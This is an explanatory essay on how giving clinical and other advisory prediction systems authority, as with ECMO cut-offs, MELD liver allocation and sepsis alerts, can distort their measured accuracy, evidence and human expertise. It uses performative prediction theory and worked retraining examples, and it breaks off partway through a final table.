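# Does giving an AI advisory system authority erode the knowledge that justified it?

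## What knowledge justifies giving a system authority?

An advisory system is software, or sometimes a formula, that predicts an outcome or recommends an action to someone who has to decide. Hospitals use such systems to choose treatments, courts to weigh the release of defendants, and employment offices to match jobseekers with training. Institutions usually give a system influence because its predictions have proved accurate, and they usually establish that accuracy while the system has no influence. Work in medicine, statistics, economics and philosophy bears on whether that influence then erodes the accuracy, the evidence for it, or the human skill that could check or replace the system.

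*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in patients with failing lungs. Some of these patients can be put on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body but requires a lot of resources and carries a real risk of complications. The model learns from patients treated from 2015 to 2020, when doctors chose who received ECMO without consulting it. It gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. In 2020, a new rule denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%. That patient is now refused ECMO because of a prediction based on data from when doctors made the decision themselves.

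An institution grants a system authority on the evidence of its validation record, which shows how accurate its scores were when nobody acted on them. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) point out in *From algorithms to action* that such a prediction is valid only on the assumption that doctors keep treating patients as they always have, yet doctors consult it in order to treat them differently. Their example is a model for advanced lung cancer that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor who withholds palliative radiotherapy because of that prediction does harm, since fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The model could meet every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for risk models and still lead to that decision.

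Some hospitals test a system without letting it influence care. In a silent trial, which *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends before live use, a model runs in the background while clinicians work without it. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model this way on 1,052 admissions to its heart services between January and June 2024. When each child was admitted, the model predicted their length of stay, and according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026), the researchers stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. Because a silent trial doesn't change anyone's behaviour, it can measure a model's performance without the model's influence distorting the result, but it cannot show what happens once behaviour changes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that hospitals have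 no formal guidance for silent trials and that researchers differ widely in how they describe and report them.

Liver transplantation has been through the whole sequence with real patients. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) began as a way to predict deaths among patients having a shunt placed in the liver, as *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models* recounts. Researchers then found that it also predicted 90-day deaths on the transplant waiting list, and in 2002 the United States adopted it to allocate livers. Burak, Meeberg and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of the Model of End-Stage Liver Disease for Liver Transplant Allocation*, tested it on 320 patients whom Alberta had listed between 1998 and 2002. A different Canadian algorithm set priorities in those years, so no transplant depended on a MELD score. The formula is short enough to work out by hand. De Ferrante,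 van Rosmalen and colleagues (2024), in *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, give the version in use at Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany, the Netherlands and several other European countries:

MELD = 6.43 + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR)

Creatinine indicates kidney function, bilirubin indicates liver function, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a creatinine of 2.0, a bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.5 scores about 22 and, other things being equal, is offered a liver before a patient who scores 15.

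### Degrees of authority

A system's authority is the degree to which its output determines the decision. In a silent trial, the output has no effect on the decision. Optional advice may have little effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a computed recommendation of the best programme for each jobseeker and largely ignored it. A default has more authority, because the output stands unless someone steps in. The ECMO cut-off would be a default if a consultant could override it by recording a reason. In Balcarcel and colleagues' version, it is a binding rule. MELD is close to a binding rule. Some diagnoses earn a patient exception points, but otherwise the score sets the patient's priority. If a Eurotransplant centre fails to renew a patient's laboratory values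 in time, the patient's score drops to 6, the lowest possible, however ill he is.

The person with the right to decide may not control the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal, such as a manager, and her subordinate investigate a set of possible projects. She learns which project suits her best with probability E, and he learns which suits him best with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal, because it is likely to serve her better than a blind choice. He then has real authority without formal authority, which happens in a share (1 − E)e of all decisions. The same model can be applied to a doctor, as principal, who uses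 a risk score in place of a subordinate. If she works up one case in five herself (E = 0.2) and the score produces a recommendation in nine cases out of ten (e = 0.9), the score determines the decision in 72% of cases, even though she has the right to decide all of them.

The model also has a consequence for how hard she looks. Her payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her preferred project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives g′(E) = (1 − αe)B. The right-hand side, her return on looking for herself, shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and as his aims come closer to hers. A good validation record is a reason to think well of a system on both counts, so it is also a reason to look less. Overload and urgency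 push the same way. Only the principal's half of the model carries over to software, since Aghion and Tirole's subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way, and a formula does not.

Human sign-off is therefore weak evidence of human control. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI models and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final signature. Counting how often staff follow the output doesn't help much either. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) notes that close agreement between risk scores and clinicians' actions may reflect appropriate reliance or overreliance. The log looks the same whether a doctor checks every case and agrees or follows the scores without checking.

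### Raz's test

Whether anyone ought to defer is a separate question from who actually controls the decision. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known answer. His *The Problem of Authority* considers how "subjecting one's will to that of another" could ever be justified. According to his test, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), one party has authority over another if the other is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A transplant team has reason to give a scarce liver to the patient who will die soonest without it. If the team does this better by following MELD than by judging each patient itself, MELD passes Raz's test. Raz adds that a directive replaces the reasons it rests on, so a team that reopened every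 case and treated the score as one more consideration would be using it as advice rather than as an authority.

Raz was writing about people and institutions, above all the state, so applying his account to a formula needs some care. Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something (a doctor's diagnosis), from practical authority, which gives reasons to act (a speed limit). When a hospital turns a survival estimate into a treatment rule, it moves from theoretical to practical authority, but a validation record directly supports only belief in the estimate.

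Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test grants authority too widely. A client may do better by obeying her financial adviser, but she doesn't owe him obedience, and he has no standing to demand it. Raz replied that someone can have a duty to follow without anyone having a right to rule. That reply seems sufficient for software, since a doctor answers to the patient and the hospital, not to MELD. Another of Raz's conditions is a more serious obstacle, because it excludes choices that matter more for being one's own than for being correct. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention one such choice, how to weigh longer survival against the discomfort of treatment, on which patients differ. Even a score that predicted survival perfectly would not have the authority to settle that choice.

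For a large class of decisions, statistical rules do seem to qualify for authority. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reviews a century of evidence, starting with a 1920s parole study. The psychologist Paul Meehl first drew such studies together in a 1954 book. One meta-analysis covered 136 comparisons between a mechanical rule and expert judgement. The rule was clearly better in 46%, the two were within about five percentage points in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Recht argues that the rules' advantage is almost true by definition. He assumes that predictions are scored by their average success and that everyone works from the same recorded facts. Under the usual scoring rules, the best forecast for a case is then the rate at which the outcome occurs among cases with the same facts, and counting estimates that rate better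 than intuition does. The argument applies only when there is a short list of possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the future resembles the past.

Because the test is a comparison, a justification that once held can lapse. The system may get worse, the doctors may get better, or a new treatment may arrive that the record does not cover. The justification can also hold for only some people and some matters. On Raz's account, an authority binds only the people who would do better by following it, and only on the matters where they would. For example, the original MELD score gave poorly calibrated risks for patients with low blood sodium, which is a reason to hesitate before following it for those patients but to follow it for others.

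But a score can pass this comparison by a wider margin while becoming less accurate, if the doctors it is compared with decline faster. Suppose that a score is right in 80 cases out of 100 and unaided doctors in 75. Ten years later the score is right in 74, and the doctors, who have stopped practising without it, in 65. The score's lead has grown from five points to nine, yet patients fare worse than they would have with the original doctors and no score. Raz's test was meant for deciding whether a doctor should defer today, not for judging whether a hospital's past deference was wise.

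### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy has two parts, discrimination and calibration, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. In Alberta, MELD had an AUC of 0.79 for death within three months. This means that in about 79 of 100 random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score. Random guessing would get about 50 right. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 200 patients a 10% chance of survival, about 20 of them should survive. Halving all of that model's probabilities would ruin its calibration but leave its AUC unchanged.

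De Ferrante and colleagues studied records of 13,274 Eurotransplant patients and found that risk estimates can be wrong without making the ranking of patients worse. Patients who receive a liver or leave the list are no longer counted in waiting-list deaths, and whether they leave is related to how ill they are. After a correction that gives more weight to comparable patients who stayed, the estimated risk of dying within 90 days rose by about ten percentage points, but the ranking did not improve. This hardly matters for MELD's current use, because ordering a waiting list requires only a ranking. But under a rule like the ECMO cut-off, which depends on whether a probability is above or below 10%, a ten-point error would decide who gets treatment. The kind of accuracy an institution needs to have checked therefore depends on the kind of authority it plans to give.

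A distribution shift is a change in the cases or outcomes that a system meets, compared with those it learned from. On the American liver list, Godfrey, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Predictive Power of MELD is Decreasing*, found that patients' ages had risen from 50 to 55 years and that the share with hepatitis C had fallen from 35% to 22%. The standard response is to retrain the system on data from its time in use. MELD 3.0, the American allocation score since July 2023, reweights the blood values and takes account of sex and albumin. In a comparison on American candidates from 2016 to 2018, it scored 0.869 on a measure similar to the AUC, against 0.862 for its predecessor, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. Some version of MELD already ordered the waiting list that all those candidates were on.

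### Three stocks of knowledge

Giving a system authority puts three kinds of knowledge at risk, and each can decline without the others. The first is the system's accuracy, which depends on how well its formula fits the cases it is applied to. The second is the evidence of that accuracy, which is kept in records. The third is the human expertise needed to check the system or work without it.

A system's accuracy can fall after it is adopted, and a validation study from the time of adoption won't show the decline. Recht remarks that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their validity within years. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, an influence known as performativity, and the original study won't reflect that change either.

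The evidence can also deteriorate while accuracy holds, as may have happened with MELD. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* (Tejedor, Bellón and colleagues, 2024) summarises the dispute. MELD's measured discrimination was 0.80 in 2003 and 0.70 in 2015. Critics replied that the calculation treated death within 90 days as a yes or no and ignored how long each patient was observed; a version of the statistic that accounts for this gave 0.84. Godfrey and colleagues believe the decline is real and suggest that it is partly due to hepatitis C becoming less common. But in their own figures, MELD's discrimination was 0.76 in patients with the virus and 0.74 in the rest, so a fall of 13 percentage points in the infected share would lower the overall figure by only about 0.003. Mahmud and Goldberg (2019), in *Declining predictive performance of the MELD*, observe that deaths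 on the waiting list kept falling over the same period, and infer that transplant centres were also using other tools to decide who was most urgent. Specialists with excellent data still disagree about whether the score has got worse, more than twenty years after it became the rule.

Some systems gain authority before there is much evidence to justify it. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that when outside researchers tested the model at a large academic centre, it had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

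Expertise can be lost while the other two stocks are in good order. A hospital might have an accurate score and a recent audit to prove it, but no doctor left who could make the decision unaided. Researchers call this loss deskilling. It would not show in the score's performance, and it would not harm patients until one of the other stocks failed. If the score became inaccurate, the hospital would need a sound record of the score's errors to know that it should suspend the score, and doctors who could still judge cases to take over.

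## How does acting on a prediction change what it predicts?

Once doctors treat patients according to a score, the score becomes one of the causes of the outcome it forecasts. What the doctors do can move the outcome towards the forecast or away from it.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton describes a bank that is thriving in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, and the bank, which would otherwise have survived, fails within days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He thought such prophecies occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

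Such a prophecy also leaves misleading evidence behind. Anyone who spread the rumour can cite the bank's collapse as proof, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". His real-world example was American trade unions, which excluded black workers on the ground that they broke strikes. Many of those workers, shut out of union jobs, had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the unions' claim. The mistake became clear in industries where unions began to admit black workers, because strikebreaking by them virtually disappeared. Unions that kept excluding them could not have discovered this by collecting more data.

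A prediction can also defeat itself, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong, largely because of those measures. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts low blood pressure within six hours in a patient with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. One hospital can have both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast a readmission score, which triggers follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital, with a mortality score, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

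A prediction can change its outcome even if it is correct at first, unlike Merton's prophecies, which start out false. The 9% survival rate predicted by the ECMO model may have been correct for the patients in its training data. Researchers now call a prediction self-fulfilling if it makes its own outcome more likely, whether or not it was correct at first.

### Can a published forecast be correct?

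In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in their survey *Performative Prediction*.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, which can change events. Suppose the outcome y lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the published forecast ŷ through a response function, y = R(ŷ). The forecast is correct if ŷ = R(ŷ). If R is continuous, at least one correct forecast exists. To see why, draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side.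 The graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where forecast and outcome are equal.

The slope of R is the feedback strength, b, which measures how much the outcome changes when the prediction rises by one unit. b is positive for the bank rumour and negative for the sepsis warning.

Grunberg and Modigliani used the price of a commodity, and a made-up crop can illustrate their idea. Suppose its price in dollars will be 12 − 0.5e, where e is the price farmers expect when they plant. Without a published prediction, they expect $6, so the price will be $9. An economist who predicts $9 and keeps it private will be right. If she publishes that prediction and every farmer believes her, they will plant more and the price will be $7.50. If she publishes $8 instead and they believe her, the price will be $8, as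 she predicted.

Palacio-Vera (2023) reports in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction, but objects that the forecaster must also know R, including how far people will believe her. If the farmers weight her forecast and their own guess of $6 equally, publishing $8 leads to a price of $8.50, and the correct forecast is now $8.40. Similarly, a silent trial of an advisory system tests its private predictions, but changing the system's authority can change which public prediction is correct, even if the cases stay the same.

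Later work narrowed the result without overturning it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) still held that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version.

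In hospitals, continuity is the condition most likely to fail, because many treatment rules have a cut-off. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more, and treatment lowers a certain patient's risk from 30% to 10%. Any prediction for him will be wrong, because his risk is 30% if the prediction is below 20% and he goes untreated, but 10% if the prediction is 20% or more and he is treated.

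In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that random forecasts can avoid this problem. If a random half of a large group of such patients get a score of 19.9% and the rest get 20.1%, the first half go untreated and have a 30% risk, while the second half are treated and have a 10% risk. The overall rate is 20%, which matches the average score. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond to them. But in a case like this, the forecasts pass only checks that treat nearly equal scores alike. Comparing the two halves would show that the patients with the higher score had a third of the risk. The scheme also denies half of the patients a treatment that works, so they don't benefit from its accuracy.

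### Stable and optimal models

The theory of the 1950s dealt with one forecast for a whole market or election, whereas an advisory system uses a model fitted to data to make a separate prediction for each person. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to such models in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters, such as the weights in the MELD formula, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is in use.

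Acting on a model's predictions can change either part of the distribution, the outcomes or the recorded cases. If a bank charges higher interest to applicants with bad scores, it changes the outcomes by making those applicants more likely to default. Patients can change the recorded cases, as in an example from Fybish and Susnjak where they exaggerate their symptoms because a high readmission score brings extra care.

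Performative risk is the average error that a model makes on the data it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, for example the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which measures each model's loss on the data that it would itself produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces.

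An institution can therefore check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to its own records and seeing whether the new one performs better on them. It cannot tell from those records whether its model is optimal, because they don't show what would have happened under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, but repeated retraining does not always produce a stable model.

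Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Each case belongs to one of two groups, X = 1 or X = −1. The model predicts the event with probability ½ + θX, and the event happens with probability ½ + μX + bθX, where b (ε in their paper) is the strength of the prediction's effect on the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − b) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2b). Take μ = 0.2 and b = 0.2. In the first group, the stable model predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83% and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model is less well calibrated but has a lower mean squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated predictions move the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

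A calibrated forecast can even have nearly the largest possible error. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less often if it is higher. A forecaster who mixes 50% with a figure just above it is right on average, but her mean squared error is 0.25. If she always forecasts 0%, she is off by one point on average, because the event happens 1% of the time, but her error is only 0.01.

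Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data distribution whenever it is deployed. Their framework can therefore describe how patients' outcomes respond to a score, but not effects that build up over years, such as doctors getting out of practice.

### A risk score with growing authority

Consider a patient whose risk of a serious complication is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Doctors set the intensity of treatment, from 0 to 1, at min(1, kρ), where ρ is the patient's score. The observed risk is then

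0.5 − 0.4·min(1, kρ)

Here k is how strongly treatment follows the score, which is one aspect of the score's authority. At k = 0, the score has no influence, as in a silent trial. At k = 3, any patient with a score of 1/3 or more receives full treatment. The score is 0.5 throughout, which is the patient's true risk without treatment.

| Authority (k) | Treatment intensity | Observed risk | Apparent overestimate |
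|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5/3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The more authority the score has, the less accurate it appears. At k = 3, an auditor would find 10 complications among 100 such patients, where the score had forecast 50. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* warns that a model of untreated risk will appear to overestimate risk if researchers check it on patients who received the treatment.

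While treatment is below its maximum, the observed risk is 0.5 − 0.4kρ, so the feedback strength, which is the change in risk per unit increase in the score, is b = −0.4k. This is −0.4 at k = 1 and −0.67 at k = 5/3. At k = 3, it is −1.2 for scores below a third and zero for scores above that, where treatment is already at its maximum.

The 0.4 in this formula is b, the benefit of full treatment. If treatment did nothing, b would be zero and the score would stay accurate at any level of authority. This is why Balcarcel and colleagues expect the models behind the most successful interventions to look the least accurate. They suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, since a model that appears to overestimate risk when clinicians follow it closely may be succeeding. But this pattern doesn't prove success, because the observed risk at k = 1 would also be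 30% if the patient's untreated risk were really 30% and the treatment did nothing.

### Two meanings of "accurate"

The accuracy of a score of 0.5 depends on whether it is meant to predict the risk without treatment or the risk given whatever treatment follows. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) estimated both for 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old, the risk of dying within ten years was about 43% with transplants as usual. Without transplants, it would have been 59% to 62%, depending on the estimation method. The 43% figure holds only while hospitals obtain and allocate kidneys as they did then, whereas the higher estimate does not depend on that policy.

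A risk estimate that reflects the treatment people end up receiving is right for a ward manager planning beds or a patient who wants to know what to expect, but it can be dangerous as a guide to treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, discuss QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients began taking during the study, so a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people went on to take the drug. An older model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. Sending new patients home because of that score would have denied them the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

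For the patient with the 50% risk, at k = 1, the performatively stable score is the one that equals the risk that results from acting on it. It solves ρ = 0.5 − 0.4ρ, which gives about 0.36. The performatively optimal score, which has the lowest mean squared error once its effect on the outcome is counted, is about 0.39.

| Score at k = 1 | What it achieves | Observed risk | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
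| 0.50 | Correct risk without treatment | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| 0.39 | Performatively optimal | 0.34 | 0.228 |
| 0.36 | Performatively stable | 0.36 | 0.230 |

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that a prediction of outcomes without the system does not, in general, minimise performative risk. In this example, the score with the largest error is also the safest for the patient, because it prompts the most treatment. The difference grows with authority. At k = 3, the stable score of about 0.23 leaves the patient with a 23% risk, compared with 10% under the score of 0.5. A hospital that insisted on a score that agreed with its records would therefore have more complications.

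The hospital also should not choose whichever score leads to the fewest complications. At k = 1 that score is 1.0, which brings full treatment but tells the patient that a complication is certain. This happens because the hospital is using one number both to inform people and to set the dose. It could instead predict the risk under each option. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) does this for patients who never start a treatment and for those who start at once and continue. Here the risk would be 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Both figures are correct at any value of k, and their difference is the benefit the doctor has to weigh.

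A system with authority over treatment should therefore be judged on how accurately it predicts the risk under each option, including no treatment. This is much harder to check than agreement with the records, because nobody sees what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. According to the dialysis study by van Geloven and colleagues, estimating these risks requires data on everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome, and it requires treated and untreated patients of every type. Researchers often can't meet the second requirement. A review cited in *The risks of risk assessment* found 58 studies of models for predicting outcomes on ECMO. All of them used only patients who had received it, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

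Giving the score authority makes such comparisons rarer. If doctors follow the score exactly, patients with the same recorded facts all get the same treatment. At k = 3, everyone who scores a third or more gets full treatment, so the only direct evidence of what would happen to them untreated dates from before the score had authority.

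## Does retraining on the results restore accuracy?

A hospital whose risk score appears too high will usually retrain it on its newest records. In the earlier example, full treatment lowers a patient's risk of a complication from 50% to 10%, and the intensity of his treatment is k times his score, up to 1. In each round of retraining, the hospital replaces the score with the complication rate it observed among such patients under the previous score.

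| Round | Score (k = 5/3) | Observed risk | Score (k = 3) | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

At k = 5/3 the swings shrink by a third each round and the score settles at 0.30. An auditor would then find that the score matches the records perfectly. But 30% is the patient's risk on half treatment, which he gets because his score is 0.30. It is not his risk with no treatment or with full treatment. The original score of 0.50 looked badly wrong but kept his risk at 17%.

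At k = 3 the score never settles. A high score leads to full treatment and few complications, so the retrained score is low. The next patients get less than a third of the treatment, and 38% of them have the complication. Over many rounds the average risk is 24%, compared with 10% if the hospital had not retrained the score.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to converge to a single performatively stable model:

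ε < γ/β

When the model's parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε (sensitivity), measured by how much probability has to shift and how far. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit (smoothness), and the loss curves upward by at least γ everywhere (strong convexity). For the squared error of a single score, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the example ε is 0.4k, so retraining settles if k is below 2.5.

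Each of these assumptions matters. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate for ever, however weak the feedback is. A treatment cut-off also breaks the condition, because a tiny change in the score can greatly change the outcome. With a cut-off at 20%, the patient whose risk is 30% untreated and 10% treated would get scores of 30% and 10% in turn. If the hospital has a limited number of records, the guarantee has a stricter requirement, ε < γ/(2β), which means k below 1.25 in the example. It also requires a number of records per round that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

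The hospital at k = 3 can easily stop the alternation by moving its score only halfway towards the observed risk each time. The scores then run 0.50, 0.30, 0.22, 0.23 and stay at 0.23, the performatively stable score. This score matches the records, but it does not recover the untreated risk that the validation record described.

### Naive updating

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use "naive updating" to mean replacing a score with one fitted to recent records, without accounting for the old score's effect on those records. In one of their examples, a score for emergency admissions correctly identifies a drug as dangerous, so doctors take patients off it and admissions fall. If analysts then fit a new score to the prescriptions from before the doctors acted and the admissions from afterwards, the drug looks safer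 than it is, and doctors who trust the new score have less reason to stop it. The same problem could affect influenza vaccination. A well-vaccinated population has little influenza, so a naive risk assessment might suggest that it no longer needs the vaccine.

Liley and colleagues also prove that the pattern in the table is general, assuming that a higher score leads to more intervention and that intervention lowers risk. Under these assumptions, exactly one score equals the risk that remains after people act on it. If the outcome responds too strongly to changes in the score near that value, retraining ends up alternating between two scores. They show that a better method of fitting the model can perform worse in use, so an institution may reject an improved model because of the effects of the old one.

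When predictions are self-fulfilling, retraining tends to confirm the original error rather than overcorrect it. Balcarcel and colleagues continue their ECMO example to a second round. The rule denies ECMO to patients with an earlier stem-cell transplant, more of them die, and the retrained model lowers their predicted survival from 9% to 0%.

Liley and colleagues accept naive updating where nobody acts on the score, or where the institution only wants to know what will happen under current practice. Retraining can also correct ordinary drift, such as that caused by an ageing population. But when a score appears to overestimate risk, it may be out of date, or people may have acted on it and prevented the outcome. These causes are hard to tell apart, and naive updating treats every discrepancy as drift.

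### A simulation on 130,000 admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, measured how much naive updating might harm a model, using records of 130,000 intensive care patients in Boston and New York. For their main experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and simulated its use in the next. In 5% of the cases where the model had correctly predicted death, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as though the warning had saved the patient, but left the blood tests and vital signs unchanged. In 1% of the cases where it had correctly predicted survival, they changed the outcome to death, to represent neglect by doctors who trusted the model too much. They then retrained the model and reset its threshold so that it still caught 90% of deaths.

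After one retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model that had not influenced anyone's care. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. Among 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in Liley and colleagues' examples. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model an input showing which patients' care it had influenced, and also tried dropping those patients from the data, but neither restored the lost specificity.

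These are large losses for a model that saves one in twenty of the patients it correctly flags, and the assumed neglect probably explains much of them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients die, and the model flags 90 of them and leaves 396 of the survivors unflagged. The 5% benefit turns four or five deaths into survivals, and the 1% neglect turns four survivals into deaths. If the model still ranked patients the same way, the benefit would lower the AUC by less than 0.01 and the neglect by about 0.02. The rest of the fall in AUC would have to come from how the retrained model learns from the altered outcomes. The neglect also directly lowers specificity, because the threshold must be set to flag 90% of deaths, and those deaths now include some patients who looked safe.

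The study's averages also support this. Over all rounds, a 5% benefit combined with the neglect lowered specificity from 0.60 to 0.48, while a 50% benefit lowered it only to 0.41. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their headline figures include a rate of neglect that they chose rather than observed.

The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023, with a wider range of results. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The preprint's fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a loss of 39%, the top of that range.

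The journal version kept two other experiments. In one, a hospital used a model that predicts kidney injury and later built a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths, so the first model had altered the data used to train the second. The second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity as a result. In the other experiment, doctors used both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction could change a patient enough to make the other model's prediction obsolete. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

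The preprint's warning that a model may eventually make itself unusable is hard to reconcile with its finding that performance levels off. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the senior author Girish Nadkarni says that predictive models should not be regarded as unreliable but need regular maintenance.

### Recovering the untreated risk

Retraining can also reveal how strong the feedback is. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome has two parts: a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and the model's own prediction multiplied by b. In the example, the stable signal is the untreated risk. At k = 3, and for scores up to a third, the observed risk is

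0.5 + bρ, with b = −1.2

Hardt adds a regularisation penalty, δ, that pulls predictions towards zero. The retrained score is then the observed risk divided by 1 + δ. He proves that retraining converges if the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. With a penalty of 0.5, the score at k = 3 settles at about 0.19 instead of alternating for ever.

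That number matches neither the untreated risk nor the 28% risk that patients have under it. But the hospital can calculate the untreated risk from two rounds of retraining, without waiting for the score to settle. Suppose the hospital starts with a score of 0.2.

| Score | Treatment intensity | Observed risk | Next score (risk ÷ 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.260 | 0.173 |
| 0.173 | 0.52 | 0.292 | 0.195 |

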